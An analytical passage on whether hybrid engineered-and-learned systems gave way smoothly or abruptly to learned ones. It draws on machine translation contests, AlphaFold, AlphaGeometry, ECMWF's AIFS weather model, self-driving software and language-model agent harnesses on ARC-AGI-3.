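Cho and colleagues' network has an encoder and a decoder, like the attention-based speech recognisers. They pointed out that it could generate translations as well as score them, but they used it only for scoring because generating candidates for the phrase table would have taken too much computing.

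A few months later, three of the same researchers used such a network to translate whole sentences by itself. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) calls this a "radical departure" from using a network as part of an existing system. The new network replaced the phrase table, the separate language model and the alignment program all at once. But it was also a small step, because a close relative of the network, without attention, had already been used that summer for the minor task of scoring phrases in the hybrid system.

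### The translation contests of 2015 and 2016

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in translating news. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports 102 entries from 24 institutions in 12 directions of translation. The organisers took about 1,500 sentences from English newspapers and about as many from newspapers in each of the other languages, and hired professionals to translate them. Researchers then ranked up to five anonymous translations of a sentence at a time. These rankings gave 569,287 comparisons between pairs of systems, though the judges often disagreed.

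In 2015, a fully neural entry from Montreal tied for first place in translation from English into German, ahead of fourteen others. The same group came fourth of fifteen from English into Czech, sixth or seventh of thirteen from German into English, and tenth of fourteen from Finnish. A year later, Edinburgh entered a neural system in eight directions. WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016) reports that it won four of them outright and tied for first in three.

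In the last direction, English into Russian, a rule-based commercial system called PROMT won by a wide margin. A hybrid and Edinburgh's neural network tied in the group behind it. The hybrid used neural translation models as features in a phrase-based system, according to the title of its paper in the WMT (2016) proceedings. From Russian into English, the judges scored the hybrid higher than the fully neural system, 0.45 against 0.16, although the two officially tied. So when one contest included every generation of translation system, their ranking still depended on the language.

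The results from English into German also show why human judges were needed:

| Entry | BLEU | Human score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, neural | 34.2 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Edinburgh, syntax-based | 30.6 | 0.29 | 3 |
| PROMT, rule-based | 23.4 | −0.03 | 5–10 |
| Edinburgh, phrase-based | 28.4 | −0.26 | 13–14 |

The syntax-based system is statistical and builds sentences from grammatical units. The judges preferred PROMT to the phrase-based system, although PROMT scored five BLEU points lower. BLEU gives higher scores to translations that use the same words as the reference, and phrase-based systems had been tuned to BLEU for years. Bojar and colleagues conclude that automatic scores can't fairly compare systems of different kinds, such as a hybrid and its successor.

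Despite that warning, BLEU is the easiest way to see the trend, because researchers can run systems from different years on the same test. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2018) gives BLEU scores by year for English–German on the 2013 test, and an earlier talk with the same title (Sennrich, 2016) adds the syntax-based systems.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
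| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | |
| Fully neural | | | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

The best score rose from 20.3 to 22.0 in the two years to 2015, or 0.85 a year, so the trend value for 2016 is 22.85. The neural system reached 24.7, which makes the jump

(24.7 − 22.85) / 0.85 = 2.2 years

and the pace afterwards was about one and a half times what it had been. That is close to the jump in chess in 2020. It may be somewhat too high, because Edinburgh used this test set, among others, to decide when to stop training its networks.

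On its own, the neural row rises far more abruptly, by 5.8 points in a year, but neural systems probably overtook the older ones earlier and more gradually than that suggests. The 18.9 is for a Montreal system, and human judges in 2015 rated a Montreal entry level with the best syntax-based one. Either BLEU scores the early networks too low or the 18.9 belongs to a weaker version than the one that competed.

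### What made the neural system win

Edinburgh's basic network would have lost. From German into English it scored 28.5, against 35.1 for the university's own phrase-based system. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, list what they added:

| German–English, 2016 test | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Basic network | 28.5 |
| With back-translated text | 36.2 |
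| With four saved versions of the network combined | 37.5 |
| With a second network that works from right to left | 38.6 |

*Back-translation* accounts for most of the gain. Translated texts are scarce, but ordinary English news is plentiful. The researchers machine-translated millions of English sentences into German and trained the German-to-English network on the pairs. The German contains mistakes, but the network has to learn to write the English, which is genuine.

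A phrase-based system had always had this advantage, because its separate language model can train on any amount of untranslated text. The network lost this advantage when its designers dropped the language model. As with the syllable recognisers in German, much of the old system's apparent superiority came from text that the new one hadn't been given. Once someone found a way to supply that text, the network overtook the phrase-based system within a year.

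Some handwork remained in neural translation. Sennrich and colleagues transcribed Russian into Latin letters so that an automatic procedure could split words of both languages into shared fragments. They also removed accents from the Romanian input after noticing that the texts used them inconsistently, which raised the score by 1.4 points. That step relied on a person's knowledge of Romanian, but the system would still be called neural.

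The improvement in 2016 was large for readers who wanted fluent English but very small for those who wanted an accurate translation. Judges that year also rated translations into English from 0 to 100, once for fluency and once for whether the meaning was right. Sennrich compares Edinburgh's network with one of the anonymous online services in four languages. The network scored 13% higher for fluency and 1% higher for meaning. In one of its sentences, a man is attacked "by the racket", because the German word *Schläger* can mean either a thug or a racket.

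### Google's switch

Google began moving its public translation service to a neural network in September 2016, starting with Chinese into English. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) compares the network with the phrase-based system it replaced. Bilingual raters scored 500 sentences in each direction from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From Chinese into English, the old system averaged 3.69, the network 4.26 and human translators 4.64.

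Google described such results as a reduction in errors of about 60%, but the figure is the share of the gap to human translators that the network closed: (4.26 − 3.69)/(4.64 − 3.69) = 0.60. The human translations also scored well below 6. The test used single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, without their context, which probably made the machine and human translations look more alike than they would in a long document.

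The test gives another example of BLEU differing from human judgement. An extra stage of training directly on BLEU raised an English–French system's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, while its score from human raters went from 4.46 to 4.44. Google left this stage out of the systems it tested on its own data.

Google used far more computing power than the hybrid systems did. Devlin and colleagues trained their network in 12 hours on one graphics processor. Google's basic English–French model trained for six days on 96 processors, over a thousand times as much processor time, though the chips differed. Part of the change from hybrid to successor was therefore an increase in spending. But Edinburgh won its contest with a university's resources, so the extra spending can't have been decisive.

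In translation, hybrids and the neural networks that replaced them both improved the record somewhat faster than before, but neither put it close to ten years ahead of the trend. Strong hybrids appeared in 2014, and by the end of 2016 the largest service was replacing its old system with a network. Speech recognition took about a decade to make the same change. Translation may have moved faster partly because its hybrids came late, when the more general design was nearly ready.

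### Protein structure: distances first, then the whole fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment may take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years the organisers collect sequences whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet published, so no entrant can look up the answer.

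The usual score for a predicted protein structure is GDT. To calculate it, one lays the predicted chain over the real one and averages the shares of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their true positions. Shares of 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% give a score of 70. A prediction that scores above about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment.

In the hardest category, teams have no similar protein of known structure to copy from. The best team's median score there was about 40 in 2016 and had not clearly risen in the previous ten years. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018 with a median of 58.9, and its successor, AlphaFold 2, reached 87.0 in 2020.

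The first AlphaFold, described in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), was a hybrid. It began by collecting related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across species are probably neighbours. Biologists had known this for decades, and statisticians had built formulas to detect it. AlphaFold fed the output of such formulas into a neural network, which estimated the distance between each pair of amino acids, giving a probability for each of 64 distance ranges.

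The rest of the program turns these probabilities into a shape. Each pair contributes an energy of

−log [p(distance given this protein) / p(distance in general)]

If the network gives a distance of 8 ångströms a probability of 0.40, and such pairs are generally that far apart 10% of the time, the energy is −log(0.40/0.10) = −log 4 = −1.39. A distance with a probability of 0.05 and the same general frequency has an energy of +0.69. The program adds up the energies of all pairs, adds a term, taken from an older program, that keeps atoms from overlapping, and bends the chain little by little to lower the total. It repeats this from many starting shapes. Dividing by the general frequency serves the same purpose as in the speech hybrids, where it kept common sounds from counting twice.

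By Senior and colleagues' standard, AlphaFold predicted 24 of the 43 hardest structures well, and the next best team predicted 14. Yet much of the progress in 2018 didn't depend on DeepMind. The runner-up's median score was 52.5, so without AlphaFold the record would still have risen by about 12 of the 19 points. Several teams had been adding deep networks to their programs to predict which amino acids touch. The best of these predictions were right 27% of the time in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. The learned component improved steadily over those four years, while the final structures improved mostly in 2018. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who works on the problem, estimated after the contest that the field had made two rounds' worth of progress in one.

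AlphaFold 2 dropped the separate energy function and the step that bent the protein chain to minimise it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that works directly on a table of aligned sequences from related proteins. It keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly updates each table from the other. It also updates the entry for amino acids A and B from those for A and C and for C and B, since the three distances have to form a possible triangle. A final stage places every amino acid in space, and training adjusts the whole network to make those positions right. In the old system, errors in the final shape could not be used to correct the network that had estimated the distances.

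Half of AlphaFold 2's predictions in 2020 had a backbone within 0.96 ångströms of the experimental structure. The equivalent figure for the next best method was 2.8 ångströms. Most of the rival teams, which were far behind this time, were still building hybrids.

Whether that was a jump depends on which years set the trend. Compared with the decade before 2016, when the score barely rose, both steps are enormous. But someone who took the rise from 40 to 58.9 as the new pace would have expected about 78 in 2020, and AlphaFold 2 was only about a year ahead of that pace. The hybrid round gave two years' warning, but few acted on it. Two fast years after ten slow ones could easily have been luck, since the hardest category has only a few dozen proteins and their difficulty varies from round to round.

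AlphaFold 2's inputs still contain a good deal of biological knowledge. The system needs databases of sequences biologists have gathered over decades, and search programs based on hidden Markov models to find and align a protein's relatives. It can also use known structures as templates. It uses fixed values for the lengths and angles of the chemical bonds within each amino acid. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply when a protein has fewer than about thirty known relatives.

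Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, predicted structures without the alignments. Their program instead gets evolutionary information from a network trained on millions of separate sequences. It was much faster, but on the 2020 proteins it scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. Unlike in Go, removing the engineered input still made the program much less accurate.

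### Olympiad geometry with a deduction engine

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school pupils six new problems a year, each worth 7 points. Contestants must write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

Geometry was the first part of competition mathematics where machines did well. A *deduction engine* is a hand-written program that applies rules such as "if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the opposite angles" until nothing new follows. It gets stuck when a proof needs a point or line that isn't in the diagram. For example, one can prove this rule about equal sides by drawing a line from the top of the triangle to the midpoint of the base, which makes two identical triangles. One could add endlessly many points, and the engine has no rule for choosing a useful one.

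AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, uses a language model to choose which points to add to a diagram. The engineered deduction engine deduces all it can, the model suggests a new point, and the engine tries again. The engineered component again produced the training data for the learned one. The researchers drew random diagrams, had the engine deduce facts about them, and picked out the proofs that needed an extra point.

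They tested versions of the program on 30 past olympiad problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 10 |
| Deduction engine, with added algebra | 14 |
| Engine, with extra points chosen by hand-written rules | 18 |
| Engine, with extra points chosen by the language model | 25 |

Improvements to the engineered part of AlphaGeometry had already helped it solve four more problems. Replacing the hand-written rules with the model, while keeping the same engine, added another seven. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26 of the same problems, by the paper's estimate. AlphaGeometry 2, with a better model and a faster engine, solved 42 of 50 past problems, compared with 27 for the first version.

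In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry 2 on that year's olympiad together with AlphaProof, a system for the other subjects. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and was trained by reinforcement learning on the proofs that passed. The two systems solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions. The systems didn't compete under the same conditions as the pupils, because people first translated the problems into formal language and some solutions took up to three days.

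### General models in 2025

A year later, systems without Lean or a geometry engine did better. A version of DeepMind's Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, including the one for the geometry problem, and scored 35 points within the official time. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model.

| System | Year | Method | Points | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
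| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Formal proofs, deduction engine | 28 | Two mathematicians invited by DeepMind |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | Ordinary language | 35 | Olympiad coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | Ordinary language | 35 | Three former medallists engaged by OpenAI |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | 2025 | Formal proofs, geometry engine | 30 | Olympiad coordinators |

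OpenAI published its solutions so others could check them, but it hadn't entered officially. A company that announces only its good results will look better than one that must report all of them. The start-up Harmonic also claimed to have solved five problems in 2025, with formal proofs. Its claim was easier to check than most because Lean verifies the proofs, so people need only confirm that the formal statements match the problems.

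The hybrids had therefore not fallen far behind. Harmonic's system solved as many problems as the best general models, and Seed-Prover scored five points lower. None of these systems solved the sixth problem. The system that replaced the 2024 hybrid scored 7 points more than it had, which is the value of one problem.

Even that may overstate the improvement, as the 2025 exam was probably easier. Pupils needed 29 points for gold in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so the AI systems went from one point below the gold threshold to exactly on it. With only six problems a year, luck on a single problem can change the score by a sixth of the total.

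The larger change was in what the systems needed from people. In 2024, DeepMind had to translate the problems, wait for days and use a special engine for one subject. In 2025, a general model worked from the same paper the pupils got. The amount of computing behind either result isn't public and may have been very large. MathArena, a group that tests models on new contests, gave the 2025 problems to models that were publicly available at the time. The best scored 13 points, too few for a bronze medal.

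There was hardly a trend to break, because no earlier system had come close to a medal on the whole exam. Geometry did have an earlier record, and the hybrid system raised it from 10 problems solved to 25.

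## Hybrids in service: weather forecasts, driving and language-model agents

Contests show which system does best on a set of test items, while records of working services also show how long operators run old and new systems side by side and what stops them from switching the old ones off. Google probably used both in speech recognition for part of 2019 and 2020. Weather services have run both for longer, and most of their learned forecasts still depend on the physical models they outperform.

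### How a learned forecast gets its starting point

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, repeating the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. To start, it needs the wind, temperature and humidity in every cell, but nobody measures most of these values. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its physical model. Most observations come from satellites, which detect radiation rather than measuring temperature or humidity directly.

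ECMWF fills the gaps through *data assimilation*, which uses new observations to correct a recent short forecast. For a single temperature, the simplest version is

corrected value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

where K is the forecast's error variance divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's. Suppose the forecast for a cell is 12°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer shows 15°C but is typically 2°C away from the average for the whole cell. K is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the corrected temperature is 12.6°C.

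ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, does this for all the variables together. It looks for the starting state that makes a run of the physical model over several hours best fit both the earlier forecast and the observations from those hours. Meteorologists call the result an *analysis*.

ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), takes the analyses for the present and six hours earlier and predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It then treats its prediction as the new present, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. In training, it first learned to predict one step and then sequences of up to 72 hours.

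AIFS's training data also came from assimilation. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that machine-learned weather models learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with the physical model, and from ECMWF's daily analyses. AIFS also needs a new analysis for every forecast, whereas the finished networks in speech and chess could run without the engineered systems that had supplied their training labels.

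### AIFS beside the physical model

AIFS went into full service on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version, which produces many forecasts at once to show the range of possible weather, followed in July. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5–15% lower than the physical model's for most variables, on forecasts of up to 15 days. For precipitation, its advantage is up to a day, so its five-day forecast can be as good as the physical model's four-day forecast. AIFS also predicts tropical cyclone tracks substantially better, but tends to underestimate the cyclones' strength.

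ECMWF (2026) told users that the gain in skill over physical models was similar to ten years of research and development. If that's right, this one swap brought more years of progress than the new acoustic model in speech or the new evaluation in chess. But it is a round figure from the system's developer, and other measures show a smaller gain. ECMWF's 2025 evaluation also reports that the physical model's ensemble had 10% smaller errors in temperature and wind near the ground, in a year when upgrades brought that model its largest improvement in over a decade. For those two variables, AIFS's advantage is about as large as the gain from one exceptionally good upgrade.

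Learned models had also begun to rival physical ones in research published in 2022 and 2023. ECMWF ran several of these models, built by other organisations, in real time until May 2026. Anyone following their forecasts would have seen much of the gain before AIFS entered service.

Part of a learned model's advantage can come from blurring its forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely, and none on the other. A forecaster who picks one town is either right about both or wrong by 20 mm in both, so the average total squared error is (0 + 800)/2 = 400. A forecaster who predicts 10 mm for both towns always has a total squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. The second forecast scores better even though it describes weather that can't happen.

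Training a model to minimise squared error rewards this kind of hedging. When ECMWF made the single-forecast version of AIFS less smooth in 2026, its scores on such measures fell slightly, but Chantry, Clare and colleagues considered the new forecasts more useful (*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, 2026). Blurring can't explain the whole advantage, though. An ensemble can represent both possible storms separately, and in ECMWF's own comparison the AIFS ensemble still improves on the physical one by up to 25%, although it does worse on some measures high in the atmosphere.

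### A better analysis that made the forecasts worse

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded its physical model and AIFS together. The physical upgrade linked the atmosphere more closely with the ocean and sea ice and produced a more accurate analysis. But when developers gave this analysis to the first version of AIFS, its forecasts got worse. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%.

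The old version of AIFS had learned from analyses with particular errors, and the upgrade changed those errors. The hypothetical digit-reading machine had the same problem when its engineers installed a better reader but kept the rule that corrected the old reader's mistakes.

The developers had five months of trial data from the upgraded model. Training AIFS on a mix of this data and older analyses worked better than training it on the new data alone as a last step. The second version of AIFS performed well with the new analysis, except for temperatures near the ground in some regions. In the Arctic, where the upgrade had changed how the physical model treats snow on sea ice, errors measured against the analysis were up to 30% higher than before. The deterioration was less evident when Chantry and colleagues compared the forecasts with observations.

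This dependence makes the physical model hard to remove, but it also gives ECMWF a reason to remove it, because each major change to the physical system can now force developers to retrain the learned one. Partly for this reason, ECMWF wants a system that goes from observations to forecasts without an analysis. But in 2026 it told users that standalone learned systems hadn't yet been proven in daily operation, and that only the physical system could provide the full range of forecasts at the required resolution. The physical model's cells are about 9 km across, compared with 31 km for AIFS.

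### A physical model with learned parts

NeuralGCM, built mainly by Google, keeps a hand-written solver for the large-scale movement of air and uses a neural network for processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. At each step, the network takes the state of one vertical column of air and estimates how these processes will change it. The solver combines this estimate with the movement of air between columns.

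Earlier researchers had also put learned parts into physical models, but they trained those parts separately before inserting them. Some of the resulting models became unstable or drifted, and under realistic conditions they remained considerably worse than the best physical models. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) wrote the solver so that training could trace a forecast error back through hundreds of steps to the network's weights. They began training with six-hour forecasts and lengthened them to five days.

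The NeuralGCM tests used 732 forecasts from 2020, a year left out of the model's training. For the first one to three days, NeuralGCM and GraphCast, a fully learned forecasting model from Google DeepMind, had the lowest errors. NeuralGCM's ensemble had lower errors than ECMWF's physical ensemble for almost all variables and forecast lengths, on a grid eight times coarser. NeuralGCM's single forecasts were also less blurry than GraphCast's and reproduced the balance of large-scale winds better. When both models had trained only on data up to 2017, GraphCast's errors tended to grow on later years' weather, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

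These results suggest that earlier weather hybrids were weak largely because their parts were trained separately, and that engineers can train a hybrid's parts together without removing the hand-written one. AlphaGo Zero introduced joint training and removed most hand-made parts at the same time, so it was harder to tell which change helped. NeuralGCM can also learn from data other than analyses while keeping its solver. In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), researchers trained a version on satellite rainfall estimates, because physical models and reconstructions of past weather both represent rain poorly.

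Fully learned models are attractive partly because they are simpler to build. Kochkov and colleagues count 5,417 lines of code in GraphCast and 376,578 in a physical model from the US weather agency. But GraphCast's count leaves out the assimilation system that supplies its starting state.

### Learning the whole chain

Several groups are trying to replace that system as well. ECMWF's prototype, AI-DOP, learns to predict future observations from past ones, without using analyses in training or in operation. It takes in the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows and builds its own internal description of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) reports that the prototype runs every day and can produce a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving. It uses only some of the available kinds of observation and still relies on ECMWF's existing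 software to collect and prepare them.

ObsCast, a regional system, also uses no physical model at any stage. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) suggests that organisations with enough local observations could use this approach without the expense of running a physical model. Regional forecasting is easier than global forecasting in one respect, because developers can choose a region with many weather stations.

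Google's WeatherNext 3, which is already in operation, replaces only part of the forecasting chain. Global analyses appear every six hours and take time to produce, so the latest one is between 6 and 12 hours old by the measure in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). The model adds satellite images only about an hour old and makes a new forecast every hour. At 14:00, for example, it has images up to 13:00, but the latest analysis is from 06:00. The developers use ECMWF's physical model to forecast two hours ahead from that analysis, and feed the result for 08:00 into WeatherNext 3. They also trained the production version on experimental data from ECMWF's May upgrade, so a change at ECMWF affected Google's learned model.

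The learned share of weather forecasting has therefore grown in large, separate steps. AIFS replaced the whole physical forecast model at once, while assimilation stayed engineered. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (October 2026) still described most AI weather models as starting from an analysis produced by assimilation. Weather services may also choose to keep their physical models. ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026) says the aim is to combine the strengths of AI and physical modelling, not to replace physical modelling. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, likewise treats AI as a complement to the physical models behind its severe weather warnings in *Exploring future forecasting*, and stresses that public trust depends on reliability.

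### Driving

A conventional self-driving system has separate modules for perception, which finds the lanes, cars and people around the vehicle; prediction, which estimates where the cars and people will move; and planning, which chooses a path. Tesla and Waymo both say they have moved towards larger learned models, but in different ways.

Tesla said in its release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024, that a single neural network now handled driving on city streets and had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Tesla had used neural networks for perception for years, so the new version mainly extended learning to decisions about where to drive. These are company claims, and the number of deleted lines does not measure how well a car drives.

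In 2024, Waymo's researchers presented EMMA, a model built on Google's Gemini that turns camera images into a planned path. They reported strong results on public datasets, but said EMMA could process only a few images at a time, didn't use laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power. In late 2025, Waymo described the system in its robotaxis as a large shared model whose parts can train together. By its account, the system still keeps some divisions that people chose, with the parts passing each other explicit information about objects and lanes alongside what they learn to pass.

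Crash figures can't show which approach gained more. Waymo's crash rates cover a whole service, including its choice of roads and its remote staff. Most Tesla drivers supervise their cars, so Tesla's crash rates reflect the driver as well as the software. Measuring the effect of one module would require changing it while keeping the cars, roads and supervision the same.

Even a large, sudden improvement in driving would take a long time to prove. Suppose serious crashes happen once every million miles, and a new model halves that rate overnight. A fleet would have to drive 20 million miles before the expected number of crashes was 10 instead of 20. At 100,000 miles a week, that takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years. If a regulator waited for this evidence, the fleet would expand slowly and steadily even though the software had improved in one day. The operator also has to buy cars, build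 depots and persuade people to ride. Someone who saw only the number of robotaxis on the road might conclude that capability had risen slowly, when safety rules, cost and trust had set the pace.

### Hand-built code around a general model

In a speech recogniser or a chess program, the learned component sits inside a hand-built system. To make a language-model agent, people instead start with a general model and build code around it, called a *harness*, that gives it tools, keeps its memory and carries out its decisions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies one such method, the refinement loop, as the defining theme of that year's work on the ARC puzzles. The loop proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries to improve the solution. Some developers build it around commercial models.

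ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results for the same model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier moves, and condenses a long history to fit in the model's memory. The table shows scores on games that aren't public.

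| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no private reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. The second harness also cut the cost of the test at maximum effort from about $26,000 to $17,000.

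Part of this gain comes from removing a mismatch between how the models were trained and how they were tested. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. The official harness of July discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. This may also be why Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none, since a model without private reasoning has to put its thinking into notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it treats all models alike.

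Neither harness contains anything specific to a particular game. The definition of a hybrid used for Go and chess requires a hand-made part designed for the domain, so Astra in the Provider Adapter harness hardly meets it.

### Whether a harness softens the next model's step

A good harness might make progress smoother by giving today's model some of the ability that its successor will have without one. This works only if developers build the harness before the successor is released, and if the successor gains less from it than today's model does.

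OpenAI's July test allows a rough check. On the public games, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. On the private games, it scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. If the better settings raised the private score in the same proportion, Sol would score about 22%.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Gain in points | Ratio |
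|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 | 8.0 |
| Provider's context management | about 22% (estimated) | 98.6% | about 76 | about 4.4 |

The better harness widened the gap between the models in points, because it helped Astra more than Sol. The ratio between their scores was smaller with the better harness, but a score near 100% limits how large that ratio can be. Measured by the share of the possible score that each model missed, the gap also widened. Moving from Sol to Astra cut that share by 60% in the Standard harness and by about 98% in the better one. The estimate for Sol is crude, and two models from one company can't establish a general rule, but this case is evidence against the idea that harnesses matter less as models improve.

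The timing gives the idea slightly more support. OpenAI published the July result about five weeks before Astra's release, so there was little warning on this benchmark. But the company already used both settings in its own products, so users of those products benefited from them earlier. For those users, the step to Astra was smaller than the widely reported rise from 7.8% to 99.9%, which compares Sol in one harness with Astra in the other.

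Code that people write for a particular task may lose its value sooner than general support for memory. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. People still provide the environment where its programs run, but they no longer have to write a maze solver for Astra. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trend across agent research, from fixed sets of tools towards libraries of skills that agents build and reuse.
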